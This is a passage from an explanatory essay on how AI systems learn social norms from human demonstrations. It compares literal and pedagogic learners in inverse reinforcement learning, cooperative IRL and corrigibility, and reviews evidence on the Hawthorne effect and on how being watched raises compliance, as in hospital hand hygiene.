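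The showing model described the showing group better than a model of ordinary planning did, even when the ordinary model could explain odd routes as random errors. The fitted values of $\alpha$ varied widely. The best value was 1 for five of the eight rules, and 5, 10 and 20 for the others. In the park, those four values would put the detour at 54%, 79%, 93% and 99%. Other parameters also varied between the fits, so these values don't cleanly measure how hard people were teaching, and a developer could not safely use one $\alpha$ from this experiment to correct data from somewhere else.

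Ho and colleagues then gave the participants' routes to a standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithm that did not account for teaching. It recovered the true rewards better when participants were showing the task than when they were simply doing it. This is encouraging for telling people that they are teaching, but it seems to conflict with *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (2022), which warns that traditional algorithms will treat such demonstrations as sub-optimal.

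The result was good partly because the researchers did not allow the algorithm to give any tile except the goal a positive value. A literal learner would otherwise conclude that someone who circles over orange tiles enjoys them. With positive values forbidden, the highest value the algorithm could give orange was zero, which was correct for a safe colour. Norms rarely come with such a limit, because nobody knows in advance the most that people could care about something like a clean coffee machine.

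### Planning around what the learner believes

In the 2016 formula, the teacher doesn't consider how much effort a path takes. Suppose the detour in the park were so long that people took it only a tenth as often, 1.5% of the time with the rule and 0.2% without it, and otherwise walked beside the grass. The detour would be just as convincing, and the formula would still have teachers take it 53% of the time. To exclude absurd routes, the researchers had to set a maximum length and a minimum probability by hand.

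A later version of the model removes this problem. Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, presented it in 2018, and Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, developed it further. The teacher now plans over two things at once, the state of the world and the state of the observer's beliefs. In simplified form, looking only one step ahead, the value of an action is

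$$r(a) + m\,[\,b'(R) - b(R)\,]$$

where $b(R)$ is the observer's belief in the true reward function before the action, $b'(R)$ is the belief after it, and $m$ is how much the teacher cares about informing the observer. The full model adds the value of everything that can happen afterwards. With $m = 0$ the teacher is simply doing the task.

The second term can serve as a formula for $k_{\text{teach}}$, the part of the announcement's effect that comes from teaching. It implies that $k_{\text{teach}}$ differs between actions and shrinks as the learner catches on. In the park example with $m = 5$, the original probabilities and $\beta = 1$, a teacher takes the detour 34% of the time when the learner is undecided. When the learner is already 90% sure of the rule, it can learn little more from the detour, and the teacher takes it 18% of the time, close to the 15% for ordinary walkers. Even with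 an undecided learner, a teacher takes the very long detour only about 4% of the time.

If people teach norms in this way, their demonstrations should be most exaggerated at the start of a recording and again whenever they think the AI has misunderstood. In the model, the teacher knows exactly what the observer believes, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is rarely true. An office worker in front of a sensor gets no sign of what the AI has concluded. Some workers might keep exaggerating for months, while others might assume after a day that the AI has understood.

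*Communication in Action* also tested whether people would teach when doing so could lose them points. Eighty participants crossed grids where they lost 1 point for each step and 10 for each red tile. Green "jumper" tiles could carry them two squares instead of one, which strong jumpers did three times in four and weak ones once in four. Participants knew which kind they had. Those in the showing group gained 50 points if a partner could tell which kind it was and lost 50 if not.

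The showing group jumped more often, and the odds that a jump risked landing on red were about 2.7 times as high as in the doing group. A risky jump can inform the observer even when it fails, because nobody would try to jump over a red tile without expecting to clear it. A simulated teacher that thought the observer could only count outcomes jumped more often than someone doing the task but took no extra risks. The participants behaved more like a simulated teacher that expected the observer to infer its intentions.

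So people will risk a penalty to teach, at least when the lesson is worth more than the risk. Here the partner's answer was worth five times the penalty for a red tile. A worker who sets a good example for an office AI usually has much less to gain.

The later papers add less new evidence than you might expect from their number, because their coloured-tile data seem to be the 2016 data analysed again. The jumping experiment is therefore the main independent test of how demonstrators behave when they teach. In that experiment, the belief-planning model fitted even the doing group, which served as the control, better than ordinary planning did. The average weight on informing was 1.49 for the doing group and 5.68 for the showing group. The model may be flexible enough to fit noise, or people in an online study may act slightly as though somebody is watching even when nobody has asked them to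 teach.

### When frequency and effort mislead

An observer can normally judge roughly how much people care about a norm by how often they follow it and how much trouble they take over it, but neither is reliable when people are teaching.

As in the coffee-machine example, the learner estimates the difference in reward from the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. For ordinary walkers in the park, again with $\beta = 1$, this is $\ln(0.80/0.15) = 1.67$, so the learner reasonably infers that people value the detour 1.67 units less than walking beside the grass. For the teachers of the original formula, with $\alpha = 1$, the figure is $\ln(0.41/0.54) = -0.26$. A literal learner would infer that people slightly prefer the detour, and an AI that planned walks on this basis would send everyone that way.

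This is consistent with the finding that teaching helps. Exaggeration helps a learner that only has to choose between two ready-made rules, because the detour points clearly to one of them. But a learner that has to estimate how much people value each route treats the exaggeration as part of that value.

Repetition causes a related error. One detour gives odds of 7.5 to 1 in favour of the rule, and a second raises them to 56 to 1 if the learner treats the two walks as independent. That might be reasonable if the walkers were two strangers who weren't teaching. But a teacher who goes round twice has made only one decision to teach, so the second lap adds very little evidence. A teacher who expects a literal learner therefore has a reason to loop, since that learner will count each lap as new evidence.

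Teachers also concentrate on the edge of a rule, where a learner is likely to go wrong, but the edge may not be the part that matters most. The showing group on the coloured grid looped at the borders between safe colours and avoided the white tiles, because everyone already knew that white was safe. Suppose that trampling the flower beds in the park is much worse than walking on the grass, but visitors would avoid the beds whether or not there was a rule about grass. Walking round the beds would then teach a learner nothing about the grass, so a teacher would have no reason to emphasise it. After many lessons about the edge of the lawn, the learner might conclude that people care more about grass than about flowers.

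The same could happen in the office kitchen. A worker might wipe the coffee machine's steam nozzle three times because newcomers tend to forget it. The worker might then switch the machine off at the wall with one quick movement, even though leaving it on could start a fire, because nobody needs to be taught about that risk.

### Demonstrators who don't exaggerate

People who are told that an AI is learning from them may not all respond with a specially designed lesson. In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) paired participants as teachers and learners in a game about collecting coloured shapes. Some shapes earned a point and others lost one, according to a rule that only the teacher could see in action. Of 1,430 demonstrations in the second experiment, 75% simply achieved the highest possible score. Collecting the right shapes was already a workable lesson in that game, so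 teachers may have felt little need for anything more elaborate.

Learners did not always infer the intended rule. In the first experiment, with 208 pairs, those who learned from demonstrations tended to infer simpler rules than those who learned from written messages, although the statistical evidence for this was weak (p = 0.045). A learner who saw a teacher collect mostly triangles might decide that all triangles were good and everything else was bad. This is a concern for teaching norms by demonstration, because norms often have exceptions. Someone who teaches "keep off the grass" by walking round it cannot easily show that gardeners may cross.

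People also teach robots less well than they could. *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Sena and Howard, 2019) reports experiments with 30 and 36 participants, who had difficulty giving effective demonstrations. Evaluation and feedback improved teaching efficiency by roughly 169 to 180% relative to unguided teaching. Cakmak and Thomaz, roboticists at Georgia Tech, found that ordinary people teaching a robot a concept fell short of the best strategy in several ways, but taught much faster when they used it.

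When people know an AI is learning from them, their demonstrations are therefore likely to mix exaggerated lessons, ordinary behaviour and muddled attempts at teaching. Coaching would make the teaching less muddled, but it would also take demonstrators further from what they ordinarily do, so it is worthwhile if a developer wants to know the rule but not if they want to forecast behaviour.

### From coloured tiles to moral norms

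Ho and colleagues list social norms among the things people teach by demonstration. But their experiments used coloured tiles with arbitrary values, and the participants were teaching other people. The experimenters also told each teacher the right answer. With a real norm, teachers may disagree about the rule, and each will exaggerate their own version.

In *On the Origins of Dishonesty*, Houser, List and colleagues (2015) tested whether parents are more honest in front of their children. They asked 152 parents of children aged 3 to 6 to toss two coins in private and report the result. Two green sides won a prize, which should happen a quarter of the time. Parents who were alone reported a win 46% of the time, and parents whose child was in the room did so 33% of the time (p = 0.09). If dishonest parents always claimed a win and nobody lied to their own disadvantage, about 28% of the parents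 who were alone were willing to cheat, compared with 11% of those with their child. The gap was larger when the prize was a toy for the child, with 58% reporting a win alone and 29% in front of the child (p = 0.01).

The parents may have been modelling honesty or trying to avoid looking dishonest, and Houser and colleagues say both motives could be at work. The child, who had just played a game of matching cards to the coins, could also have reported a lie. Unlike the work with tiles, this study therefore doesn't separate the effect of teaching from the effect of being watched.

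*Learned Generosity?* (Ben-Ner, List and colleagues, 2015) describes another experiment with parents, in which 147 children, nearly all aged 3 to 5, and their parents played the dictator game. Some parents knew that their child would see how much they gave to a stranger. Fathers gave more when they knew this, as did parents whose children had been generous to begin with, but parents overall did not. The belief-planning model might instead have predicted that parents would make the most effort for children who hadn't yet learned to share. Children whose own first choice wasn't an equal split then moved towards whatever the adult had done, so a parent's show of generosity could become the child's idea of what is normal.

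Research on people teaching norms to robots has mostly studied methods other than demonstration. *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023) describes participants who taught a simulated healthcare robot to behave appropriately. *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* reports that people teaching norms to a simulated robot naturally mixed instructions with feedback on what it had done, depending on how expert it seemed and how well it was learning. In *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies*, Chi and Malle (2023) report that changes in people's trust in the robot also affected how they taught. People evidently adjust their teaching to what they think a machine has understood, as the belief-planning model predicts, although instructing a robot or evaluating its attempts is different from demonstrating a behavior.

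The ultimatum-game experiments combined a moral norm with a machine learner, but gave participants only one way to comply. Nobody seems to have run an experiment in which people can follow a moral norm in several ways, some more instructive than others, and only half of them are told that a machine will learn from the recording of what they do.

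## Setting the learner to recognise teaching

A developer who expects people to teach can build that expectation into the learner. The *literal learner* of the last section works backwards from the formula for doing. A *pedagogic learner* works backwards from the formula for showing:

$$P_{\text{ped}}(R \mid j) \propto P_{\text{show}}(j \mid R)\,P(R)$$

A learner set to recognise teaching treats a path as one that a teacher chose over the alternatives, so it also uses the paths the person didn't take as evidence. Some researchers call this learner "pragmatic", after pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies what speakers imply.

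In the park, the two learners draw nearly the same conclusions when $\alpha = 1$, but not when $\alpha = 5$. If a visitor walks beside the grass, the literal learner, as before, gives "keep off the grass" a probability of 68%. The pedagogic learner assumes that a teacher who wanted to show there was no rule would have cut across the lawn 99% of the time, so it becomes 98% sure of the rule. That is right if the visitor was teaching, but far too confident if the visitor was only heading for the bus stop, in which case 68% is right.

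### A game with a shared reward

The case for expecting people to teach draws heavily on *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016. They describe learning as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. The human has reason to teach and the robot has reason to learn, though no rule requires either, because a robot that understands the reward earns more of it for both.

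In their example, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. The human first makes two items, either two of a kind or one of each. The robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that the human prefers staples and makes 90, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, the human's items are worth 1, which is 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

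The human should switch where the two totals are equal:

$$1 + 50 = (2 + 90)(1 - \theta), \quad \text{so} \quad \theta = \tfrac{41}{92} \approx 0.446$$

By symmetry, one of each is the better choice up to 51/92, or 0.554. An expert would choose it only at exactly 0.5. So expert behaviour isn't always the best demonstration, even for a robot that assumes its demonstrator is an expert.

The robot here is a literal learner. A pedagogic learner would take "one of each" to mean that $\theta$ lay between 0.446 and 0.554, but it would still make 50 of each. In this game, the human's teaching therefore produces all of the gain, and the robot's recognising it would add nothing.

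Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared expert and instructive demonstrations on a grid. The robot watched for the first half of the game, then started from a random square and had to collect reward alone. The reward depended on 3 or 10 features of each square, and the researchers tried 500 random sets of weights. The expert demonstrator simply maximised its own reward. The instructive one chose the path $\tau$ that maximised

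$$\phi(\tau)^{\top}\theta - \eta\,\lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau) \rVert^2$$

Here $\phi(\tau)$ is the total of each feature along the path, $\phi_\theta$ is the total the robot would expect on average from someone with weights $\theta$, and $\eta$ sets how much communication counts. In the paper's example, the expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while the instructive demonstrator visited both areas of high reward. A standard IRL robot lost less reward after instructive demonstrations than after expert ones, and its estimates were closer to the truth on two other measures (p < 0.0001 for all three).

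The robot did best when it assumed the human was moderately reliable. It learned nothing if it assumed the human behaved randomly. If it assumed perfection, many reward functions predicted the same path, so the demonstrator could not show which one was right. A developer who wants instructive demonstrations should therefore avoid a very high $\beta$, the parameter for how reliable the robot assumes the human to be.

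These demonstrators were programs that computed a good lesson, so the experiment shows how much teaching could help but doesn't measure how much people's teaching helps. The best pair of strategies also requires the human and the robot to coordinate beforehand, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left open how the two would do this.

### How people read a demonstration

People face the same choice when they watch each other. In 2018, Ho and colleagues showed 464 routes from the coloured-tile experiment to new participants, who judged which colours were safe. Half the routes came from people showing the task and half from people just doing it. They also told some participants that the person who made the route knew they were watching and was trying to show them the safe colours. They gave this instruction for both kinds of route, so it was sometimes false.

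Expecting to be taught raised observers' confidence about as much as actual teaching did, but improved their accuracy much less. Routes from people who were showing raised the odds of a correct judgement by a factor of 1.5, while the instruction raised them by a factor of 1.14 (p < 0.05). On a scale from 0 to 100, confidence rose by 3.3 points when the demonstrator was teaching and by 3.6 points when the observer read the instruction.

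Observers who wrongly believed that someone was teaching them did not do detectably worse, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out some harm. In *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues added a simulated observer that had to infer both the rule and whether the demonstrator was teaching. It rated the showing routes as more likely to be lessons than the doing routes (p < 0.001). A recording therefore contains some evidence of whether the person in it was teaching, so a learner need not rely entirely on the developer's assumption.

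### Which mistake costs more

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which wrong assumption does more damage. Write $U$ for the payoff that the person and the learner share, such as the accuracy of what the learner infers. The first subscript marks whether the person is teaching or just doing the task, and the second whether the learner is pedagogic or literal. Then

$$U_{\text{teach, ped}} \;\ge\; U_{\text{teach, lit}} \;\ge\; U_{\text{do, lit}} \;\ge\; U_{\text{do, ped}}$$

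The proof takes three steps. A pedagogic learner is by definition the best response to a teacher, so with a teacher it does at least as well as a literal learner. A literal learner, by the definition of a teacher, does at least as well with a teacher as with someone who is just doing the task. And a literal learner is the best response to someone who is just doing the task, so with that person it does at least as well as a pedagogic learner. In any task, then, a learner that mistakes teaching for ordinary behaviour does at least as well as one that mistakes ordinary behaviour for teaching.

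The middle step needs checking before anyone relies on this result. It holds if the developer wants to identify a rule and people's exaggerations make the rule easier to identify. It fails if the developer wants to forecast where visitors walk, because teachers' detours make a literal learner's forecast worse, and the ranking then no longer follows. It also fails for demonstrators who would prefer that the learner get the norm wrong.

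Milli and Dragan then tested both learners on the coloured-tile data. As the theory predicts, the pedagogic learner did significantly worse with people just doing the task than the literal learner did with people teaching. Surprisingly, the literal learner also did slightly better than the pedagogic learner with people who had been asked to teach, though not significantly. The pedagogic learner did better with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, so its weaker result with real teachers must come from how they differ from the modelled ones.

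Some people in the teaching group were apparently not teaching, since only 70.0% of the group fitted the model of teaching better than the model of doing. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with that mixture, the pedagogic learner's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal learner's hardly changed. Most teachers in the shape-collecting game of Sumers and colleagues likewise just played for the highest score, although their own points didn't count during the lesson and there was no penalty for an instructive move.

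The mixture is only part of the explanation, because an accuracy of 90% would still have beaten the literal learner. Milli and Dragan attribute the rest to unidentified departures from the model. They also tried to fix the problem by giving the pedagogic learner a model that mixed teaching with doing. This model predicted people's actions much better, but the learner was no better at inferring the rule.

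A model can predict behaviour better and still be worse at inferring the rule behind it, as a small example from the paper shows. Suppose behaviour *a* occurs only under rule A, behaviour *c* only under rule B, and behaviour *b* under either. A model that accurately predicts how often *c* occurs will fit the data well, but this doesn't help the learner, because *c* already identifies the rule and only *b* leaves it in doubt. In the example's nine observations, two of the three occurrences of *b* came from rule B. The model that fitted four times as well treated *b* as equally likely under both rules, while the worse-fitting model leaned towards B and so inferred the rules better. Developers should therefore compare models by how often they recover a known rule, not by how well they predict behaviour.

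### When a literal learner can't be corrected

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) argue the other side in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, showing that a literal learner can leave people with no way to correct it. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more, with the person going first. There are two possible designs. The wide one needs both new blocks at the side, and the tall one needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

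Someone who wants the wide design must put their block at the side. Someone who wants the tall one, and isn't trying to signal, will put it there half the time. A block at the side therefore doubles the odds of the wide design and can do no more. If the robot's initial belief in the wide design is $b$, its belief afterwards is at most

$$\frac{2b}{1 + b}$$

If the robot starts with a 20% probability that the person wants the wide design, seeing them put a block at the side raises it to 33%. The robot still thinks the tall design is more likely, so it puts its own block on top and completes the tall one. Putting a block on top would also have led to the tall design, so a person who wants the wide one can't get it. A pedagogic robot avoids this problem by assuming that someone who wanted the tall design would have put a block on top, since that rules out the wide one. It therefore takes a block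 at the side as a clear request for the wide design.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that this responsiveness is valuable even if the robot's model of people is inaccurate. But the robot also responds to signals that nobody meant to send. Suppose that 20% of people actually want the wide design (an invented share). The literal robot always builds the tall one and is right 80% of the time. The pedagogic robot is right every time with people who signal. With people who don't, it misreads half of those who want the tall design, so it is right only 60% of the time. Overall, it is right more often than the literal robot only if more than half of the people signal.

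The theorem covers games in which each goal has its own signal and signalling does not reduce the reward. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested it in simulation, without human participants. A person working beside a robot can see what it builds and might learn the convention after a few attempts. A worker recorded by a sensor on a coffee machine gets no such feedback, so the result is less relevant to recorded demonstrations.

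### What a teacher leaves out

A pedagogic learner also draws conclusions from what a teacher doesn't do. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) gave 85 preschoolers a toy with four hidden functions, including a squeak. After an adult said "This is how my toy works!" and demonstrated the squeak, children found an average of 0.72 of the other three functions. The average was 1.3 when the adult broke off, saying she had forgotten to do something, 1.2 when she seemed to discover the squeak by accident, and 1.15 when she demonstrated nothing.

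The children's inference was reasonable. A helpful adult who knew about the other functions would have shown them, so their absence from the lesson suggested that they didn't exist. The inference was wrong only because the experimenter had deliberately held those functions back. When the lesson was interrupted or the teacher didn't know about the other functions, the omission had another explanation, and the children went on exploring.

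Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, found that signs of teaching did not restrict exploration in children who discovered for themselves how a toy worked. The restriction seems to depend on watching a demonstration, which is how the AI learns here.

Norms have exceptions that a demonstration may never include. In an invented example, gardeners may cross the grass, and the learner initially gives this exception a probability of 50%. A pedagogic learner assumes that a teacher who knew of the exception would show it in 80% of lessons, so one lesson without it lowers the probability to 17%, and ten lower it to about one in ten million. A literal learner that expects a gardener to appear in 5% of recordings lowers the probability only to 49% after one recording without a gardener and 37% after ten. The pedagogic learner's near-certainty would be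 a mistake if the teachers left gardeners out because none of them was a gardener. All ten lessons would then omit the exception for the same reason, so the later ones would add almost no evidence.

What a teacher leaves out also depends on the pupil. In a second experiment with 64 children, Bonawitz and colleagues found that those who overheard a lesson given to another child discovered 0.75 further functions on average, close to the 0.50 among children who were taught directly. Those who overheard the same lesson given to an adult discovered 1.31. The researchers' explanation is that a lesson omits what its pupil already knows, so a listener can learn from the omissions only if they know about as much as the pupil. An AI that watches a worker show a new colleague how to use the coffee machine should therefore be careful about what it infers from omissions, because the worker won't mention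 obvious things such as not pouring milk into the water tank.

A learner can ask about a gap in the demonstrations instead of guessing what it means. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee across a table and passes a laptop at varying distances. The distance may vary because the person doesn't care about the laptop, or because they were concentrating on keeping the cup upright. Their robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, names them, and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. In a study with 12 people, a normalised measure of the robot's performance rose by 0.021 when it named the feature, but fell by 0.018 when it just asked for more demonstrations and by 0.016 when people first watched what it had learned.

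Those changes are small, and in the study, the robot named the right feature every time by design. The method also needs a list of features to check, so a robot won't ask about gardeners unless somebody has listed them.

### A third rule in the park

Omissions mislead a learner that expects too complete a lesson. A different problem arises when the learner considers a rule that the teacher never thought of. So far the park has had two candidate rules, "no rule" and "keep off the grass". Now let the learner also consider "stay far from the grass". The table gives the probability of each route for people who are just doing the task under each rule, and then for people who are teaching "keep off the grass" with $\alpha = 1$. (All the numbers are again inventions.)

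| Route | Doing, no rule | Doing, keep off | Doing, stay far | Teaching "keep off" with two rules in mind | Teaching "keep off" with three rules in mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the grass | 60% | 5% | 1% | 5% | 9% |
| Beside the grass | 38% | 80% | 9% | 41% | 74% |
| Wide detour | 2% | 15% | 90% | 54% | 17% |

A teacher takes the detour to make it obvious that there is a rule. The literal learner gives the stricter rule a probability of

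$$\frac{0.90}{0.02 + 0.15 + 0.90} = 0.84$$

and leaves only 14% for the rule that the teacher meant. The detour was a good lesson for a learner choosing between two rules, and this learner is choosing among three. A teacher who had thought of the stricter rule would have seen the danger and usually walked right beside the grass. The same teacher, with the same rule to teach and the same wish to be clear, takes the detour 54% of the time or 17% of the time depending on which misunderstandings come to mind.

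Switching to a pedagogic learner doesn't solve this. If it assumes that the teacher had all three rules in mind, it gives the stricter rule a probability of 83% when $\alpha = 1$ and 99.9% when $\alpha = 5$, since a careful teacher of "keep off" would almost never have taken the detour. It does better if it assumes that teachers only try to distinguish their own rule from having no rule (or, if there is no rule, from "keep off"). The stricter rule then gets 57% and "keep off" 37%. Under this assumption, a teacher of either rule would often take the detour, so a single walk can't show which rule is being taught.

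More lessons may not help the literal learner either. If the teachers have two rules in mind and $\alpha$ is 5, they take the detour 79% of the time. Each further walk then typically multiplies the odds of the stricter rule over "keep off" by about 2.6, so the AI would end up certain of a rule that none of its teachers believed in.

### Choosing a setting

For a developer who wants to pick a rule from a list, the literal learner is the safer default, even when people have been asked to teach. The main evidence for this is Milli and Dragan's test, which used one data set about coloured tiles. A developer would be sensible to repeat the comparison on a small scale by giving some demonstrators a known rule to teach and counting how often each learner recovers it.

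A pedagogic learner is worth trying where people can see how the machine responds and have had time to learn what their signals do. It may also be needed where exaggeration would spoil the result, such as when a developer wants to know how much people care about a norm. Either way, the developer should have some evidence that people are teaching. Merker and colleagues are similarly cautious in their method, and don't assume that a demonstrator attended to a feature unless the robot has just asked them to.

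Milli and Dragan suggest helping people to teach instead of making the learner's assumptions more elaborate. There is now good evidence that training people to teach works, at least for physical skills. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026), in *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, trained 10 novices with visual cues for the path, grip and speed of each movement, while 10 others practised without them. Robots that learned from the trained group's later, unaided demonstrations picked up a block 75% of the time, compared with 14% before training. The control group's success rate went from 17% to 15%. Two months later, robots taught by the trained group handled fruit successfully 85% of the time, compared with 46% for the control group.

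The cues taught people to move consistently, which suited that robot, but Sun and colleagues tested only one kind of learner. Someone teaching a norm needs different help. In the park example, the developer could tell teachers which rules the AI is considering, including stricter ones, and ask them to show how close a visitor may come to the grass. If a literal learner sees one walk beside the grass as well as the detour, its belief in the stricter rule drops from 84% to 39%, and "keep off" becomes the most likely rule at 58%.

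The AI could also ask questions. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes a robot that tracks which features its teacher covered reliably and asks about the others by having the teacher choose between two possible paths. In the park example, it would be enough to ask whether people may walk beside the lawn or should take the long way round.

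## Estimating how much being watched raises compliance

Even demonstrators who don't want to teach may comply more because they are being watched. A developer who wants to correct for this effect needs to know how large it usually is.

Medical researchers often report it as an *odds ratio*: the odds that people do something when someone is watching, divided by the odds when nobody is. This suits the model of the coffee machine, because with $\beta = 1$ the logarithm of the odds ratio is the amount that being watched adds to the value of an action:

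$$k_{\text{watch}} = \ln \frac{P_{\text{watched}}\,/\,(1-P_{\text{watched}})}{P_{\text{unwatched}}\,/\,(1-P_{\text{unwatched}})}$$

An odds ratio of 1 means watching makes no difference. In the invented office example, the rise from 60% to 85% is an odds ratio of 3.8, which gives the $k$ of 1.33 from earlier.

### The factory behind the name

Researchers often call this change in behaviour the *Hawthorne effect*, after Western Electric's Hawthorne factory near Chicago. Between 1924 and 1927, engineers there varied the lighting in rooms where women assembled telephone relays and wound coils. In the textbook version, output rose after every change, even when the engineers dimmed the lights, because the workers were responding to the attention.

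Levitt and List (2009), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, tracked down the original records of the lighting experiments in archives in Milwaukee and Boston and found no sign that changing the lighting raised output. The engineers always changed the lighting on a Monday. Output jumped on those Mondays, but it jumped just as much on Mondays when the lighting stayed the same, because workers produced very little on Saturdays. During one phase the engineers experimented in only one of the three rooms, and output rose substantially in the other two as well.

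Output was 3 to 4% higher while experiments were running than before they began, but this difference disappeared once Levitt and List compared only days from the same room and month. Workers also responded a little more to electric light, which the engineers controlled and told them about, than to daylight. This is a possible sign of a subtler effect, but a typical change in electric light raised output by less than 1%. The study that gave the effect its name is therefore poor evidence that people reliably work harder under observation.

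### Small averages in the reviews

McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014), in *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect*, gathered 19 studies that set out to measure the effect, all but one in health research. Twelve found at least some evidence of it. In the eight studies that tested the effect of observing people or telling them about the research, the pooled odds ratio was 1.21, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.03 to 1.41. An odds ratio of 1.21 would raise a cleaning rate from 60% to 64%. Answering questions about one's own behaviour had a smaller effect, with an odds ratio of 1.07. The results varied so much that McCambridge and colleagues doubted there was a single effect to estimate.

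*Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care* (Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues, 2022), a newer review, gives more reason for doubt. It pooled 15 later studies of primary care, outpatient clinics and healthy people, and found an odds ratio of 1.41. But the odds ratio was 1.79 in the seven studies with weaker evidence and only 1.04, which was not statistically significant, in the eight with stronger evidence. Much of the apparent effect may therefore come from poor study design.

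These averages cover varied outcomes, including pain, falls, drinking and blinking. People can't easily change some of these, and may not know which result the researchers want. Someone who knows a norm usually knows what an onlooker would approve of, so being watched could well have a larger effect on compliance with norms.

### Clean hands in hospitals

Hand cleaning in hospitals is a better comparison for the coffee machine, because it is quick and staff know the rule. Many hospitals send auditors to the wards to record how often staff follow it. Electronic dispensers can count every use, so researchers can see whether use changes when the auditor leaves.

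Srigley and colleagues (2014), in *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring*, used a location system to track dispenser use and auditors' movements in two hospital units for eight months. Staff used dispensers within sight of an auditor 3.75 times an hour, compared with 1.48 for dispensers out of sight at the same time. The dispensers near the auditor had averaged 1.07 uses an hour the week before. The rate in the few minutes before auditors arrived was only 1.50, which suggests the increase didn't come from auditors choosing busy periods.

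Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues, in *Out of sight, out of mind*, found something similar on two transplant wards in Toronto. Dispenser use was about 2.5 times as high in the room closest to the auditor, and the increase was smaller further away.

Counts of dispenser use don't measure how often staff should have cleaned their hands. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2018) measured compliance itself at a large hospital in Taiwan. The researchers trained 38 open observers, mostly nurses, and 93 secret ones, mostly medical students, who memorised what they saw during their normal rounds and wrote it down in code soon afterwards. The researchers then matched 3,047 pairs of observations by department, occupation, place and time. Staff complied 78% of the time in front of the open observers and 55% in front of the secret ones.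 This gives a $k$ of 1.09, not far below the invented figure for the coffee machine.

A more recent estimate comes from a German intensive care unit. Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026), in *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, had a trained student watch openly on ten mornings while Wi-Fi dispensers counted uses. The student recorded 70% compliance, which Rahe and colleagues lowered by 24%, to about 53%, to allow for the student's presence. But their own counts show that dispenser use in the same rooms was a third lower on other days, at 2.6 uses per patient per hour compared with 3.9 when the student was there. That would put ordinary compliance nearer 47%. Both estimates assume that dispenser use and compliance rise in proportion.

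Who is observing also seems to matter. A well-known hygiene specialist had recorded 80 to 85% compliance in the same unit over the years, compared with the student's 70%.

Estimates of the effect vary widely across the hospital studies. Purssell, Drey and colleagues (2020), in *The Hawthorne effect on adherence to hand hygiene in patient care*, found estimates from 4% to 65%, with a median of 36%, and judged the studies' methods generally poor. McCambridge and colleagues noted three studies of health professionals that had control groups and found no effect.

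Secret observation may underestimate the effect, because staff sometimes spot the observers. In interviews for *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation*, people who ran audits said staff soon recognised them. One described a nurse getting up to warn colleagues on a ward round that observers had arrived. Hospitals that used students as auditors found that staff recognised them after about a month. If something similar happened in Taiwan, the true unwatched compliance rate was below 55%.

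*Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting* lists three conditions that influence the effect: many opportunities to comply, low initial compliance, and a rule that is easy to follow. The office kitchen meets at least two of these, since cleaning the coffee machine takes little effort and the chance to do it comes up many times a day. A human observer there might well have an effect closer to the hospital figures than to the averages in the general reviews.

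### Generosity and pictures of eyes

The largest body of evidence concerns helpful behaviour such as giving money, donating blood and voting. In *Does observability affect prosociality?*, Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson (2018) combined 134 effects from 117 papers, with about 788,000 participants, and found a correlation of 0.141 between being observable and behaving helpfully. By the standard conversion, which assumes groups of equal size, this is a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations, or an odds ratio of about 1.7.

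The correlation was 0.170 in the laboratory and 0.077 outside it. It was largest, at 0.352, when someone was there only to watch. In one such experiment, the observers stood directly behind the participants. Repeated decisions produced larger effects than single ones (0.269 against 0.106), and only this difference remained significant when Bradley and colleagues tested the important factors together. A sensor that records the same workers every day is more like the repeated case, although people in those experiments could usually build a reputation with other players.

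Some researchers have tried to make people feel watched without an actual audience. In 2005, Haley and Fessler reported that subtle cues of being watched affected generosity in an anonymous money game. The results have not held up well. As Bradley and colleagues recount, a 2013 meta-analysis by Nettle and colleagues found that pictures of eyes made people more likely to give something but didn't increase the amount. Two 2016 meta-analyses by Northover and colleagues found no overall effect on generosity.

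Bradley and colleagues found a correlation of 0.100 for cues that only suggested an audience. But they included other methods, such as sentence-completion tasks that put people in a public frame of mind, and some studies that Northover and colleagues had left out. Pictures of eyes alone probably have little effect, so the webcam picture is somewhat less likely to explain why people rejected more unfair offers in Treiman and colleagues' experiments. However, its caption did tell them that an AI was really using their choices.

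The table shows the main estimates on one scale. The last column applies each odds ratio to a norm that 60% of people follow when nobody is watching.

| Evidence | Odds ratio | $k_{\text{watch}}$ | 60% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care and healthy people, stronger studies (Berkhout and colleagues) | 1.04 | 0.04 | 61% |
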